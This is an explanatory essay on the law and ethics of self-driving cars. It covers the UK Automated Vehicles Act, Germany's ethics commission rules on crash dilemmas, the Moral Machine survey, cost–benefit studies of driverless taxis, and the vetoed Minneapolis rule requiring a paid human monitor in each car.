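Before a car counts as self-driving, the government must authorise it as able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must then answer for how the car drives. If the car breaks traffic law, regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation.

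The Act calls a person who sits in the car and could take over the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, this person cannot be guilty of offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals them to take over, they lose this immunity when the allowed time runs out. A driverless taxi with no such person needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

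The law takes account of how people lose attention. It expects the user-in-charge to respond to a clear request, but not to notice a failure unprompted. Whether this is fair will depend on how long the car gives them to respond, because some drivers take far longer than the average of 2.72 seconds.

The Act also sets a stricter test than beating the average driver. The government must write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for safer roads overall. British courts already use this standard to judge careless driving, and it assumes a driver who is never drunk or texting. There are only rough estimates of how often such drivers crash, but the wording still gives regulators a reason to reject a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

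Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, victims can claim from the car's insurer without proving who was at fault, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Companies that hide or falsify safety information can still be prosecuted, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. But if an honest company's car killed someone through an unforeseeable fault, the company would face regulators and insurers, and probably no individual would go to trial, so to that extent Britain has accepted the retribution gap.

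The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because the immunity covers only authorised cars and hers was a prototype under test. It would not have protected McGee either, since Autopilot needs a driver to watch it. The Act's marketing restrictions are more relevant to his case, because they make it an offence to promote driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself.

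Most of this is not yet in effect. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but its main parts need detailed regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it would put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, in late 2026 no company yet has the new responsibility for a car's driving and no user has the immunity. The government planned to start a separate permit scheme for small trials of driverless taxis and buses in spring 2026, but in mid-September Waymo was still waiting for a permit in London.

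## Germany's ethics rules on who may be put at risk

Before Britain passed a law on who is responsible for a driverless car, Germany asked a panel of experts whom such a car may put at risk. The panel's rules allow driverless cars only if they reduce harm overall, but forbid some ways of reducing it.

### The commission and its rules

The German transport minister appointed the panel in 2016 and asked it to develop the "necessary ethical guidelines" for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it. The other 13 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the motorists' club ADAC, the head of the consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. None came from an organisation of cyclists or pedestrians, who have the least protection in a crash.

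The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules. These matter most for who bears the risk:

- The state may license driverless cars only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If they do, the unavoidable risk that remains is no reason to keep them off the road.
- When a crash is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
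- A car must not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.
- A car must not offset victims against one another, and people who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. A car may not, for instance, swerve onto a pavement and hit someone there to save its passenger.

The ban on offsetting follows a 2006 judgment of the constitutional court, which overturned a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state would be using the innocent people on board merely as a means of saving others.

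The commission distinguished that case from a car's software because a pilot who fires on the plane knows who will die, while a programmer doesn't know who will be in a future crash. Software that keeps the number of victims low could therefore be in everyone's interest before any crash, provided it reduces every road user's risk equally. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. It still refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only affect how many survive.

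The commission also refused to require passengers to die for others. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over the cliff. A human driver could choose to go over, but the commission objected to a programmer making that choice for the passenger in advance, even if it was the right one. The rules also forbid a car from sacrificing people who aren't involved in creating the risk, and the commission did not explain which principle applies to children playing in the road. Its practical answer was that cars should drive defensively enough to avoid such situations, and a car that slows down before a blind bend can usually stop.

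The commission also opposed forcing people to use driverless cars, so its position conflicts with Sparrow and Howard's proposal to outlaw human driving. It thought better safety alone could not justify such a law, because people are free not to use a technology.

### What entered the law

In 2021 Germany passed a law allowing Level 4 cars in approved areas. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), credits the ethics commission for the clause on unavoidable crashes. European Union rules from 2022, published on EUR-Lex, cover many of the same matters.

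| Commission's rule | German act, crash clause | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm than human drivers | Not included | Stricter: no more risk than with a competent and careful driver |
| Human life before property | Included | Included |
| No choosing by personal features | Included | Included |
| No sacrificing bystanders for passengers | Not included | Partly: people outside the car must not rank below those inside |

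Under the German act, if a remote supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger bystanders or other road users, the car must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe state.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that governs approval, uses a weaker form of the comparison with human drivers. It treats an area as suitable for the cars if they don't endanger life there significantly more than ordinary local traffic does. Suppose average drivers would cause 100 deaths over some distance and careful, competent ones would cause 70. The commission's rule would allow a fleet that caused 99 deaths, this part of the ordinance might allow one that caused 100, and the EU standard would exclude any fleet that caused more than 70.

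Another clause of the ordinance requires the federal vehicle authority to withdraw a car's permit if it cannot rule out danger to life or limb. No car could meet this standard if it were read literally, because a car cautious enough to pose no risk would hardly move. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that rules written as if safety meant no risk at all leave developers unsure of their duties and could keep the technology off the road.

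Kriebitz, Max and former commission member Lütge point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022) that the act doesn't define personal characteristics. So if a car must hit either a jaywalker or someone crossing legally, it is unclear whether breaking the traffic rules counts as a personal characteristic. They also want a clear statement on whether the number of people matters, and think public authorities, not companies, should decide this.

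Nobody has yet had to apply these rules on a large scale. Level 4 systems were not in significant use in Germany by May 2026, although many cities were testing them in public transport, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

### The Moral Machine

While the commission was deliberating, researchers were asking the public much the same questions through a website. The Moral Machine showed visitors a driverless car that was about to crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes, each of which spared some people or animals and killed others. The passengers and pedestrians differed in gender, age, fitness and species, according to Inside Science. The site ran in ten languages and drew several million visitors from 233 countries and territories. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad,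 Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that it collected about 40 million decisions in 18 months.

According to MIT News, the three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. The German rules require a car to spare humans over animals and forbid it to favor the young over the old. The commission was divided on how much the number of people at risk should count.

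The commission's view was that each person's life has the same claim to protection. The argument for sparing the young is that a 20-year-old who dies loses perhaps 60 years of life, while an 80-year-old loses about ten. But the same reasoning would count against anyone with a serious illness, and most people would be appalled by a car that chose to hit a sick person to spare a healthy one. If the commission is right, a majority vote can't settle the matter, because equal rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. A car that followed local opinion might also treat an old person differently after crossing a border, because the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

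The survey may also have exaggerated how much people want cars to discriminate. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this apparent preference came from the format of the questions. Someone who has to choose between a young victim and an old one cannot answer that the car should ignore age. When they changed the format, people overwhelmingly wanted equal treatment. The German ban on using age may therefore be closer to public opinion than the survey's 40 million decisions suggest.

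People also answer differently when they imagine themselves in the car. Three of the Moral Machine's researchers, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, had earlier surveyed Americans for a paper in *Science* (2016). Respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, and wanted others to buy them, but would rather ride in a car that always protected its passengers. They were also less willing to buy a driverless car if the law required it to minimise deaths. Such a law could increase deaths by keeping people in more dangerous, human-driven cars.

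The EU rules don't allow a car that puts its passengers ahead of everyone else, so a European buyer couldn't choose one. That should matter little to most passengers, because their safety depends far more on how often the car crashes than on whom it would protect in a rare dilemma.

### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Many people think the discussion is a distraction because such dilemmas hardly ever happen. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles, and a crash in which the car could also control whom it hit must be much rarer. The car would have to be unable to stop but able to steer accurately and detect who was in each possible path. The Uber car in Tempe failed to identify Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. The Ethics Commission acknowledged that no car could yet predict the consequences of a crash as reliably as the textbook cases assume.

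The reply is that a car also distributes risk in ordinary driving. Kriebitz and colleagues give the example of the distance a car keeps from cyclists and trucks. If a car overtakes a cyclist on its right while a truck comes towards it on its left, moving left makes the cyclist safer but puts the passenger in more danger. The table uses invented figures for a fleet that overtakes in this situation 100 million times.

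| Room left for the cyclist | Cyclists seriously injured | Passengers seriously injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.5 metres | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 metres | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A company that wanted to please its passengers would choose 1 metre, which would injure one fewer passenger and three more cyclists than 1.5 metres. The company's choice of distance would determine who got hurt more often, even though no single journey would look like a moral dilemma.

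The distance with the fewest injuries isn't necessarily the fairest. At 1.5 metres, the cyclists still suffer more injuries than the passengers, although the car creates most of the danger. One could therefore argue for 2 metres, even though it results in two more injuries in total. The commission wanted cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which favours the cyclists, but its rule on reducing the number of injuries favours 1.5 metres.

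The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the truck has passed, which would reduce both risks but take a few seconds longer. So the decision is partly about how much delay passengers should accept for other people's safety. This decision arises on almost every trip, unlike a dilemma about whom to kill, and regulators could check how companies make it by asking for the distances and speeds their software uses.

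### If 100 deaths fall to 20

A positive risk balance concerns total harm, which can fall even if some people are worse off. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year in a country of 10 million. Driverless cars replace them all and kill 20 people, of whom 15 would have died anyway and 5 would have lived. The change saves 85 people and kills 5 others, a net gain of 80 lives. The objection is that it wrongs those 5.

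The phrase "would have lived" needs care because who dies on the road depends on tiny differences in timing. If every resident ran the same risk, each of the 20 would have had a 1 in 100,000 chance of also being among the original 100, so almost certainly all 20 would be new victims. A new bus timetable or a lower speed limit would also create new victims, because either changes who is crossing which street when a car comes past. If being a new victim in this sense were enough to be wronged, a city could hardly change its traffic without wronging someone.

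The complaint is stronger if the 5 died because the computer made a mistake that a human driver would not have made in the same situation. Herzberg was probably such a victim, because an attentive driver would have had time to react. The rest of the argument concerns people like her.

#### The case that they have been wronged

The 85 people who survive are different people from the 5 who die, and a benefit to one person doesn't make up for another's death. If the state may not shoot down a plane to save a larger number of people on the ground, it seems odd that it may approve a machine that will kill some people because the machine will save others. The 5 did not agree to the exchange, and a company made money from it. The vaccination analogy is also imperfect, since a vaccinated person usually gets the protection as well as the risk, while a pedestrian may never ride in a driverless car.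 Nolte and colleagues discuss the work of Philip Koopman and William Widen, who argue that safety should mean more than a reduction in net harm.

#### The case that they have not

The switch to driverless cars cut each resident's chance of dying on the road in a year from 10 in a million to 2 in a million. The day before the switch, each of the 5 would have had good reason to accept it, and even a pedestrian who never rides in a driverless car gains from the lower risk. If the state had kept human drivers to protect the 5, 85 other people would have died, and they too could object that the state had let them die.

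The state decides which kind of driver the public must live with, because it licenses human drivers and can keep driverless cars off the road. So it can't easily argue that it would be responsible for deaths caused by driverless cars but merely lets people die in crashes caused by human drivers.

This argument works only if everyone's risk falls. The next table shows three ways to divide the same 20 deaths between cyclists and everyone else.

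| | Cyclists killed | Others killed | Change in cyclists' risk | Change in others' risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 90 | | |
| Fleet A | 2 | 18 | −80% | −80% |
| Fleet B | 8 | 12 | −20% | −87% |
| Fleet C | 12 | 8 | +20% | −91% |

All three fleets have the same positive risk balance, so a regulator who looked only at the total would approve all of them. Fleet A also meets the commission's condition that risk should fall for everyone in equal measure. Fleet B makes cyclists safer, but they could fairly ask why they gained so little. Fleet C makes cycling more dangerous so that other people can be safer, which gives cyclists a complaint even before anyone has died. Waymo's injury figures look most like fleet A's, since the reductions for cyclists and pedestrians are at least as large as the overall reduction.

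The Ethics Commission regarded any killing by an automated car as a wrong, but compared it with a death caused by a faulty airbag, for which the manufacturer is not liable if it took every precaution one could reasonably expect. On this view, the victim's family can have a just complaint even though introducing the cars was right and nobody deserves punishment. This view is easier to accept if the family receives compensation without having to prove fault, as German law already allows.

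The commission's condition also applies after approval. Suppose an update would correct the fault that killed the 5, and the company delays it because 20 deaths is already far better than 100. A positive risk balance gives the company no reason to hurry, since 20 and 15 deaths both meet it. But another of the commission's rules requires manufacturers to keep improving the cars they have already delivered, wherever this is technically possible and reasonable. Anyone the fault killed during the delay would have been wronged, however low the total.

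## Cost–benefit studies of driverless taxis in cities

A positive risk balance is a comparison of deaths only, but a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis also has to compare deaths with other effects, such as slower traffic, cheaper rides and emptier buses. Cost–benefit analysis allows this by giving every effect a money value. Governments routinely use it to judge new roads and railways, but researchers have seldom done a complete analysis of driverless taxis.

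### How the calculation works

The result of a cost–benefit study can reverse depending on what the analyst assumes would happen without driverless taxis. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, a health economics study, weighed costs against years of healthy life. Replacing human-driven taxis with driverless ones saved about $122,000 per person and gave each person slightly more healthy life. Compared with ordinary cars that people drove themselves, driverless taxis cost about $1.6 million for each healthy year gained.

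The analyst then adds up the gains and losses for everyone affected. *Beyond Traditional Public Transport* (2025) applies the French government's method to driverless cars that would carry people to and from railway stations in Paris-Saclay, a suburban district south of Paris. An analysis of this kind covers four groups:

- *Travellers* gain if trips become quicker, cheaper or more comfortable. Someone who would have made the trip anyway gains the whole difference. Someone who travels only because the trip has become cheaper gains about half of it on average, so induced travel counts as a benefit to the person making it.
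- *The operator* receives fares and pays for vehicles, energy, maintenance and supervision. The fare itself cancels out, because the passenger loses what the company receives.
- *Other people* bear the crashes, delays, noise and pollution. The French researchers priced a tonne of carbon dioxide at €250.
- *Taxpayers* pay for subsidies, road equipment and lost bus fares. Nobody knows what equipment driverless cars will need, so the researchers tried costs from €50,000 to €250,000 per kilometre of road.

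Later gains count for less than immediate ones:

net present value = sum over all years *t* of (benefits − costs) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, £100 in ten years counts as £71 today. A positive total means that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but nobody has to pay the compensation.

### The price of a death

The value of a death avoided is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay €33 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay €3.3 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. France's official value is €3.339 million, which appears in the Paris-Saclay paper as 3,339 million, a misprint.

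French roads have about five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so the expected cost of deaths is 1.7 cents per kilometre. The researchers assumed that driverless cars would crash 20 per cent less, which would save a third of a cent per kilometre, or less than two cents on a five-kilometre trip. Delaying one other driver by three seconds costs about the same if an hour of that driver's time is worth €20. Counting avoided injuries would increase the gain, but delay can easily outweigh safety because it affects so many people.

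### What the French review found

*Economic evaluation of autonomous passenger transportation services*, a review by Carreyre, Coulombel and colleagues in the *Revue d'économie industrielle*, covers 84 simulation studies and records which of 22 indicators they considered, most of them standard in cost–benefit analysis. Nearly all the studies covered service quality and fleet operation. Far fewer covered effects on other people: 61 per cent considered congestion, 26 per cent greenhouse gases and 1 per cent noise. Only 6 per cent, about five studies, considered safety, the main argument for driverless cars.

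Only two studies gave a cost–benefit result. One reported an investor's rate of return, and the other estimated travellers' gains but left out the operator's profit, congestion, safety and emissions.

The reviewers could pool results from 48 of the studies.

| Driverless service | Compared with | Vehicle distance | Travel time | Vehicles needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private driverless car | Private car | +17% | +7% | −10% | −17% |
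| Taxi, rides not shared | Private car | +23% | +17% | −17% | No estimate |
| Taxi, shared rides | Private car | +6% | +20% | −55% | No estimate |
| Taxi, rides not shared | Public transport | +464% | −52% | +727% | −26% |
| Taxi, shared rides | Public transport | +361% | −32% | +377% | −18% |

Travel time here includes waiting, which owners of private cars don't have to do, so the extra 17 per cent is not all congestion. Passengers can also do other things on the way. A trip that takes 17 per cent longer is no worse for the passenger if each minute is about 15 per cent less unpleasant, but it is unclear whether that is realistic. *Sustainable Mobility and Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of 107 papers, found estimates of the cost of time in shared-fleet driverless vehicles ranging from 34 per cent lower than in ordinary vehicles to 29 per cent higher.

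The gains are clearest for people who now take public transport, since a taxi roughly halves their travel time. The cost savings in the last two rows are based on only three or four comparisons each. Carreyre and colleagues think the best uses are in rural areas and outer suburbs, where buses run nearly empty and extra traffic does less harm.

They also kept only the scenario with the most driverless vehicles from each study. This may help explain why their 23 per cent increase is so much higher than the 6 per cent UT Arlington reported in 2026 from 26 pooled studies (*Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock*, 2026). When a taxi replaces a private car, Waymo's empty miles in California imply a larger increase than either figure.

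### Lisbon, where everyone shares

*Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), written mainly by Luis Martínez for the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, simulated the 1.2 million trips made within Lisbon on a weekday. Michelin and Nissan took part in the project. Driverless cars replaced every car and bus trip. People walked or cycled if the trip was under a kilometre, and took the metro if both ends were near a station and they had to change at most once. Everyone else rode in a driverless car, waited up to five minutes and, if sharing, accepted a limited detour.

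| Scenario | Cars needed, as a share of today's | Distance driven, whole day | Distance driven, morning peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rides, with metro | 10% | +6% | +9% |
| Shared rides, no metro | 13% | +22% | +25% |
| Single rides, with metro | 17% | +44% | +55% |
| Single rides, no metro | 23% | +89% | +103% |
| Half of car travel in shared rides, with metro | 78% | +30% | +36% |
| Half of car travel in single rides, no metro | 107% | +91% | +97% |

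The often-repeated idea that a city could manage with a tenth of its cars comes from the scenario in the first row. Having far fewer parked cars would also free space equal to nearly a fifth of the street area. Traffic still grows in that scenario, partly because cars have to carry former bus passengers, who account for about 30 per cent of the distance driven in the shared scenarios.

The result depends on everyone being willing to share rides. Passengers in the model could not refuse, but the 2025 review found that people would pay a good deal to avoid riding with strangers. If all passengers rode alone, traffic would grow by 44 per cent even with the metro running.

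The model also took road speeds as given instead of simulating how cars slow each other down. It therefore estimates how much traffic would grow but not the resulting delay, which a cost–benefit analysis would need.

### Boston, where riders leave the subway

The World Economic Forum's *Reshaping Urban Mobility with Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), written with the Boston Consulting Group, used a survey to predict how people would travel, whereas the Lisbon researchers assigned passengers to the metro by rule. The researchers gave 2,400 people in the Boston area realistic trips and eight ways of making them, each with a price and a travel time. From the answers they predicted that taxis and ride-hailing, mostly driverless, would rise from 7 to 30 per cent of trips. They then simulated two million daily trips across the city.

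The number of vehicles on the road fell by 15 per cent, the distance they covered rose by 16 per cent, and the average 12-minute trip became about half a minute (4.3 per cent) shorter. The need for parking fell by 48 per cent.

The average combines opposite results from different parts of the city. In Allston, on the western edge, the taxis mainly replaced private cars, and trips became 12.1 per cent quicker. Downtown they replaced more public transport trips than car trips, and trips became 5.5 per cent slower. In the survey a shared driverless taxi cost 35 cents a mile, making it cheaper than a $2.25 bus ride for any trip under about six miles. If the real fare were higher, fewer passengers would leave the buses and subway.

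The time saved also depends on the assumption that driverless cars use roads more efficiently. The researchers estimated that a road could carry 6.3 per cent more vehicles if 37.5 per cent of them were driverless. Cautious cars that leave long gaps might instead reduce capacity, which could eliminate the small citywide saving.

In the forecast, a charge on people riding alone cut average travel time by 15.5 per cent, a much larger effect than that of the taxis themselves. The forecast remains untested. In the talk *RoboTaxi Reboot*, Moavenzadeh (2026), the former head of the forum's mobility work, noted that Massachusetts still had no policy allowing driverless cars on public roads without a safety operator.

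### Newer studies

Recent cost–benefit studies suggest that driverless services do better where there is less traffic to disrupt. Carreyre, Chouaki and colleagues found in *On-Demand Autonomous Vehicles in Berlin* that, in a dense city, the cost of delays to car users exceeded the benefit to new passengers. Taxis that picked people up at fixed stops did less harm than door-to-door taxis.

In Paris-Saclay, where driverless cars only took people to and from trains, total driving rose by just 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. Travellers as a group gained, but more than 99 per cent of the gains went to a tenth of the people.

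Fernandes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *A regional cost-benefit analysis of replacing motorized modes*, studied trips between towns in central Portugal. They found that operators, passengers and society would all gain, most of all when passengers shared cars. They assumed that everyone would accept the vehicle they were offered and that crashes would fall by 70 per cent, which is closer to Waymo's record than the 20 per cent assumed in the Paris-Saclay study.

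*Developing a Dynamic Mobility Model for Backcasting Applications* (2025) simulates 15 years in which an operator adds 700 shared driverless vehicles a year. As the taxis improve, passengers leave the trains, which then run less often and become less attractive. A study of a single day, like the one in Lisbon, can't show this decline. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) gives a more hopeful result from Atlanta, where shared driverless shuttles within a transit service could reduce both the total distance driven and the distance driven empty.

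In *Autonomous vehicles, urban deployment, and welfare effects*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude from an economic model that driverless cars could make a city better or worse off overall, depending on their cost and how many are shared. Models that ignore congestion overstate the benefit. Researchers quoted in MIT's *Before autonomous vehicles scale up, researchers call for stronger scientific standards* say that many simulation studies don't fully document their assumptions, so a city may be unable to check a forecast before relying on it.

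### A break-even calculation

Waymo's crash record and British official values give a rough idea of how much delay its safety gain could justify. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had about 800 fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers, including 55 fewer with a serious injury or death. That is 3 fewer injury crashes per million miles, 0.2 of them serious or fatal. About a tenth of the serious or fatal crashes would have been fatal, judging by human crash rates in the IIHS data.

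The British government's values in 2018 were roughly £2 million for a death, £220,000 for a serious injury and £17,000 for a slight one. The table counts one casualty per crash.

| Avoided per million miles | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.02 | £2,000,000 | £40,000 |
| Serious injuries | 0.18 | £220,000 | £39,600 |
| Slight injuries | 2.8 | £17,000 | £47,600 |
| All | 3.0 | | £127,200 |

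*Evidence Over Ideology* (2026), a study of London street schemes, values travel time at £20 an hour, a figure from the same official guidance. At that rate, the £127,200 safety gain is worth 6,360 hours of travel time. It therefore equals the cost of delay if each taxi mile delays everyone else by a combined 23 seconds.

Empty miles make it harder for the injury saving to outweigh the cost of delay. If a taxi with Waymo's Californian record replaces private cars for a million miles of journeys, it adds about 870,000 miles of traffic, and the injury saving falls to about £115,000. That is enough to offset 13p of delay, or 24 seconds, for each extra mile.

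An extra mile driven at three in the morning delays almost nobody, but at a busy junction that lets through 720 cars an hour, one more car makes each car queuing behind it wait another five seconds. If the queue lasts a further hour, 720 cars lose five seconds each, a total delay of one hour, valued at £20. Delay at one such junction in every 150 extra miles would offset the whole safety gain.

The Boston figures suggest a similar limit. Two million 12-minute trips over 8.8 million kilometres come to about 73,000 hours of travel per million miles. If 37.5 per cent of traffic were driverless and had all replaced private cars, the injury saving would offset a slowdown of about 3 per cent. That is less than the 5.5 per cent slowdown forecast for downtown, but the city as a whole would be safer and save travel time.

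These results depend heavily on the official prices. The American transport department values a death at more than $13 million, about five times the British figure, so a city using that value would accept far more delay to prevent one. Estimates of delay are also often weak. The researchers in London counted casualties but had to assume a delay of two minutes per vehicle on the surrounding roads. Raising that assumption from one minute to two roughly doubled the net cost, whereas raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent changed the result by only about 5 per cent.

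### Multi-criteria analysis

Carreyre and colleagues name multi-criteria analysis as the other tool available to regulators. Officials list what matters, score each option on each criterion, choose a weight for each criterion, and add up the weighted scores. Because the method doesn't put a price on anything, they can include effects that are hard to price, such as drivers' jobs. The table uses invented scores out of ten.

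| Option | Injuries | Traffic | Access for non-drivers | Drivers' jobs | Total, safety-led weights | Total, traffic-led weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited taxis | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| A capped fleet | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| No driverless taxis | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

The safety-led weights are 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent, in the order of the columns, and the traffic-led weights are 20, 40, 10 and 30 per cent. The scores are the same in both cases, but the highest-ranked option is unlimited taxis under the safety-led weights and no taxis under the traffic-led weights.

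The method makes such a disagreement visible, which is useful when the public is arguing about priorities, but officials can also choose weights that produce the answer they want. Cost–benefit analysis limits this by using prices set in advance for all projects, though it tends to leave out anything without a price. Some assessments use neither prices nor weights. For example, Open Plans' *How For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC* considers safety, distance driven and parking separately.

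### Blame, consent and the freedom to drive

Some objections to driverless cars fit neither method because they aren't about how much a city gains or loses. A cost–benefit analysis gives a death the same value whether a drunk driver caused it, a manager ignored a known fault, or nobody was to blame. It can include the cost of compensation and trials, but it can't determine who should be held responsible for the death.

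Consent raises a similar problem. Some people object that pedestrians never agreed to share the street with computers, and putting a higher price on pedestrian deaths would not answer them. Officials could add consent as a criterion with a weight of 20 per cent, but then enough saved minutes would outweigh it, and the objectors reject that trade-off. The methods also add up harm across people, so the three fleets that each killed 20 people would have the same safety value, even though one of them made cycling more dangerous.

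Analysts can include the pleasure of driving in a cost–benefit study by asking people what they would pay to keep it. A right to drive is harder to include, because if adults have such a right, the government needs more than a small net benefit to take it away, just as it would for other freedoms.

Germany's ethics commission dealt with this kind of objection by ruling out some choices before anyone compared totals. A city could do the same by first rejecting any plan that raises the risk for cyclists or pedestrians or leaves victims without compensation, then using cost–benefit analysis to choose among the rest.

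## Minneapolis and the proposal for a paid human monitor

Drivers' jobs are easy to leave out of a cost–benefit study because they have no official price, but they were at the centre of the argument in Minneapolis. On 1 October 2026 the city council passed an ordinance that would have put a paid human monitor in every driverless taxi. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and two weeks later the council failed to override the veto.

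### The ordinance and the veto

Waymo began testing in Minneapolis and neighbouring St. Paul in November 2025, with fewer than ten cars and a person at the wheel of each. Robin Wonsley, a council member, complained in her newsletter *Ward 2 Updates* (2025) that the company had told the mayor's office about the testing a week earlier, but the council heard only after the press did. She compared this with the arrival a decade before of Uber and Lyft, which the city spent years trying to regulate.

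Minnesota has no specific law on driverless cars, and its driving laws are mostly written for cars with a human driver. Some council members thought this allowed companies to start a service, but Scott Dibble, a state senator drafting his own rules, thought it prohibited them from doing so. The legislature debated several bills in the spring of 2026 but passed none.

Rogelberg's *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (2026) describes a city rule that Wonsley and three colleagues proposed in September. Each taxi would carry a licensed driver with "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration", whom the company would pay at least the minimum wage. According to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026), the company would also need a city licence, and the sponsors gave safety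 and jobs as their reasons for the rule. Council member Jamal Osman added that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". Waymo called the proposal a de facto ban.

A year earlier, Boston councillors had proposed requiring a human operator in every driverless taxi and banning the taxis until the city had studied the effect on drivers' jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025).

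MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports the public hearing of 22 September. Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, said his earnings paid for his family's rent and groceries and feared that Waymo and Tesla would replace him. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, said drivers sometimes cancelled his rides without warning and wondered whether his disability was the reason. Other supporters of driverless taxis cited Waymo's crash record or described Uber and Lyft drivers who broke traffic rules. Council members had asked city staff for a report on safety and likely job losses, due in October, but they passed the ordinance on 1 October.

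Frey's spokesperson called the measure "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to take the matter away from cities, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Frey had some reason to expect the state to step in. In 2023 he vetoed a pay rule for ride-hailing drivers that the council passed 7 to 5. The council passed another over his veto in 2024, Uber and Lyft threatened to leave, and the legislature then set a statewide minimum pay rate and barred cities from setting their own.

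On 15 October the council voted seven to five to override the new veto, two votes short of the nine it needed. Wonsley promised another attempt. Waymo was still testing with people at the wheel and was not yet carrying passengers, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). In the same week St. Paul's council asked its planning commission to study the cars and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and protection for workers.

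### How much driving work is at stake

Supporters of the ordinance spoke of "thousands" of local drivers. Headcounts are a poor measure of how much work drivers do, because many drive only a few hours a week. Lyft alone had more than a million drivers in the United States and Canada in the last three months of 2018.

Hours are a better measure. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in September 2026, according to Rogelberg, and was giving about half a million rides a week in June, or roughly 125 per car. If an Uber driver gives two rides an hour, counting the wait between them, one driverless taxi does a little over 60 hours of a driver's work each week. A fleet of 200 would do about 12,500 hours a week, the work of about 310 full-time drivers or 830 people who each drive 15 hours a week.

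The real loss would be smaller, since some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken the bus or stayed at home. But drivers who kept their work might earn less, because they would compete with driverless taxis for passengers.

Goldman Sachs projected that driverless taxis would have about 8 per cent of American ride-hailing by 2030, up from less than 1 per cent in 2025. If the whole market grew by 9 per cent over that period, human drivers would have as much work as before. But Waymo puts most of its cars in a few cities, so drivers there could lose a lot of work even if the national total for human drivers barely changed.

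Driverless fleets also create jobs, though probably far fewer than they replace. If remote staff spent ten minutes on each request for help from Waymo's California cars in the third quarter of 2026, the work came to about 27,000 hours. Human drivers would have worked about two million hours to give that quarter's roughly four million rides. Cleaning, charging and repairing the cars takes more labour than answering these requests and has to happen near the cars, whereas remote staff can work anywhere. The assistant who misjudged a stopped school bus in Austin, for example, was in Michigan.

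### A safety rule as protection for income

A driverless taxi with a monitor aboard requires as many paid hours per ride as an Uber. At $16 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, and two rides an hour, the monitor adds $8 to the cost of each ride, and the company still has to pay for its sensors and remote staff. It would have little reason to launch, so Waymo seems about right to call the ordinance a ban. The ordinance would have protected drivers mainly by keeping the taxis out, and few drivers would have worked as monitors.

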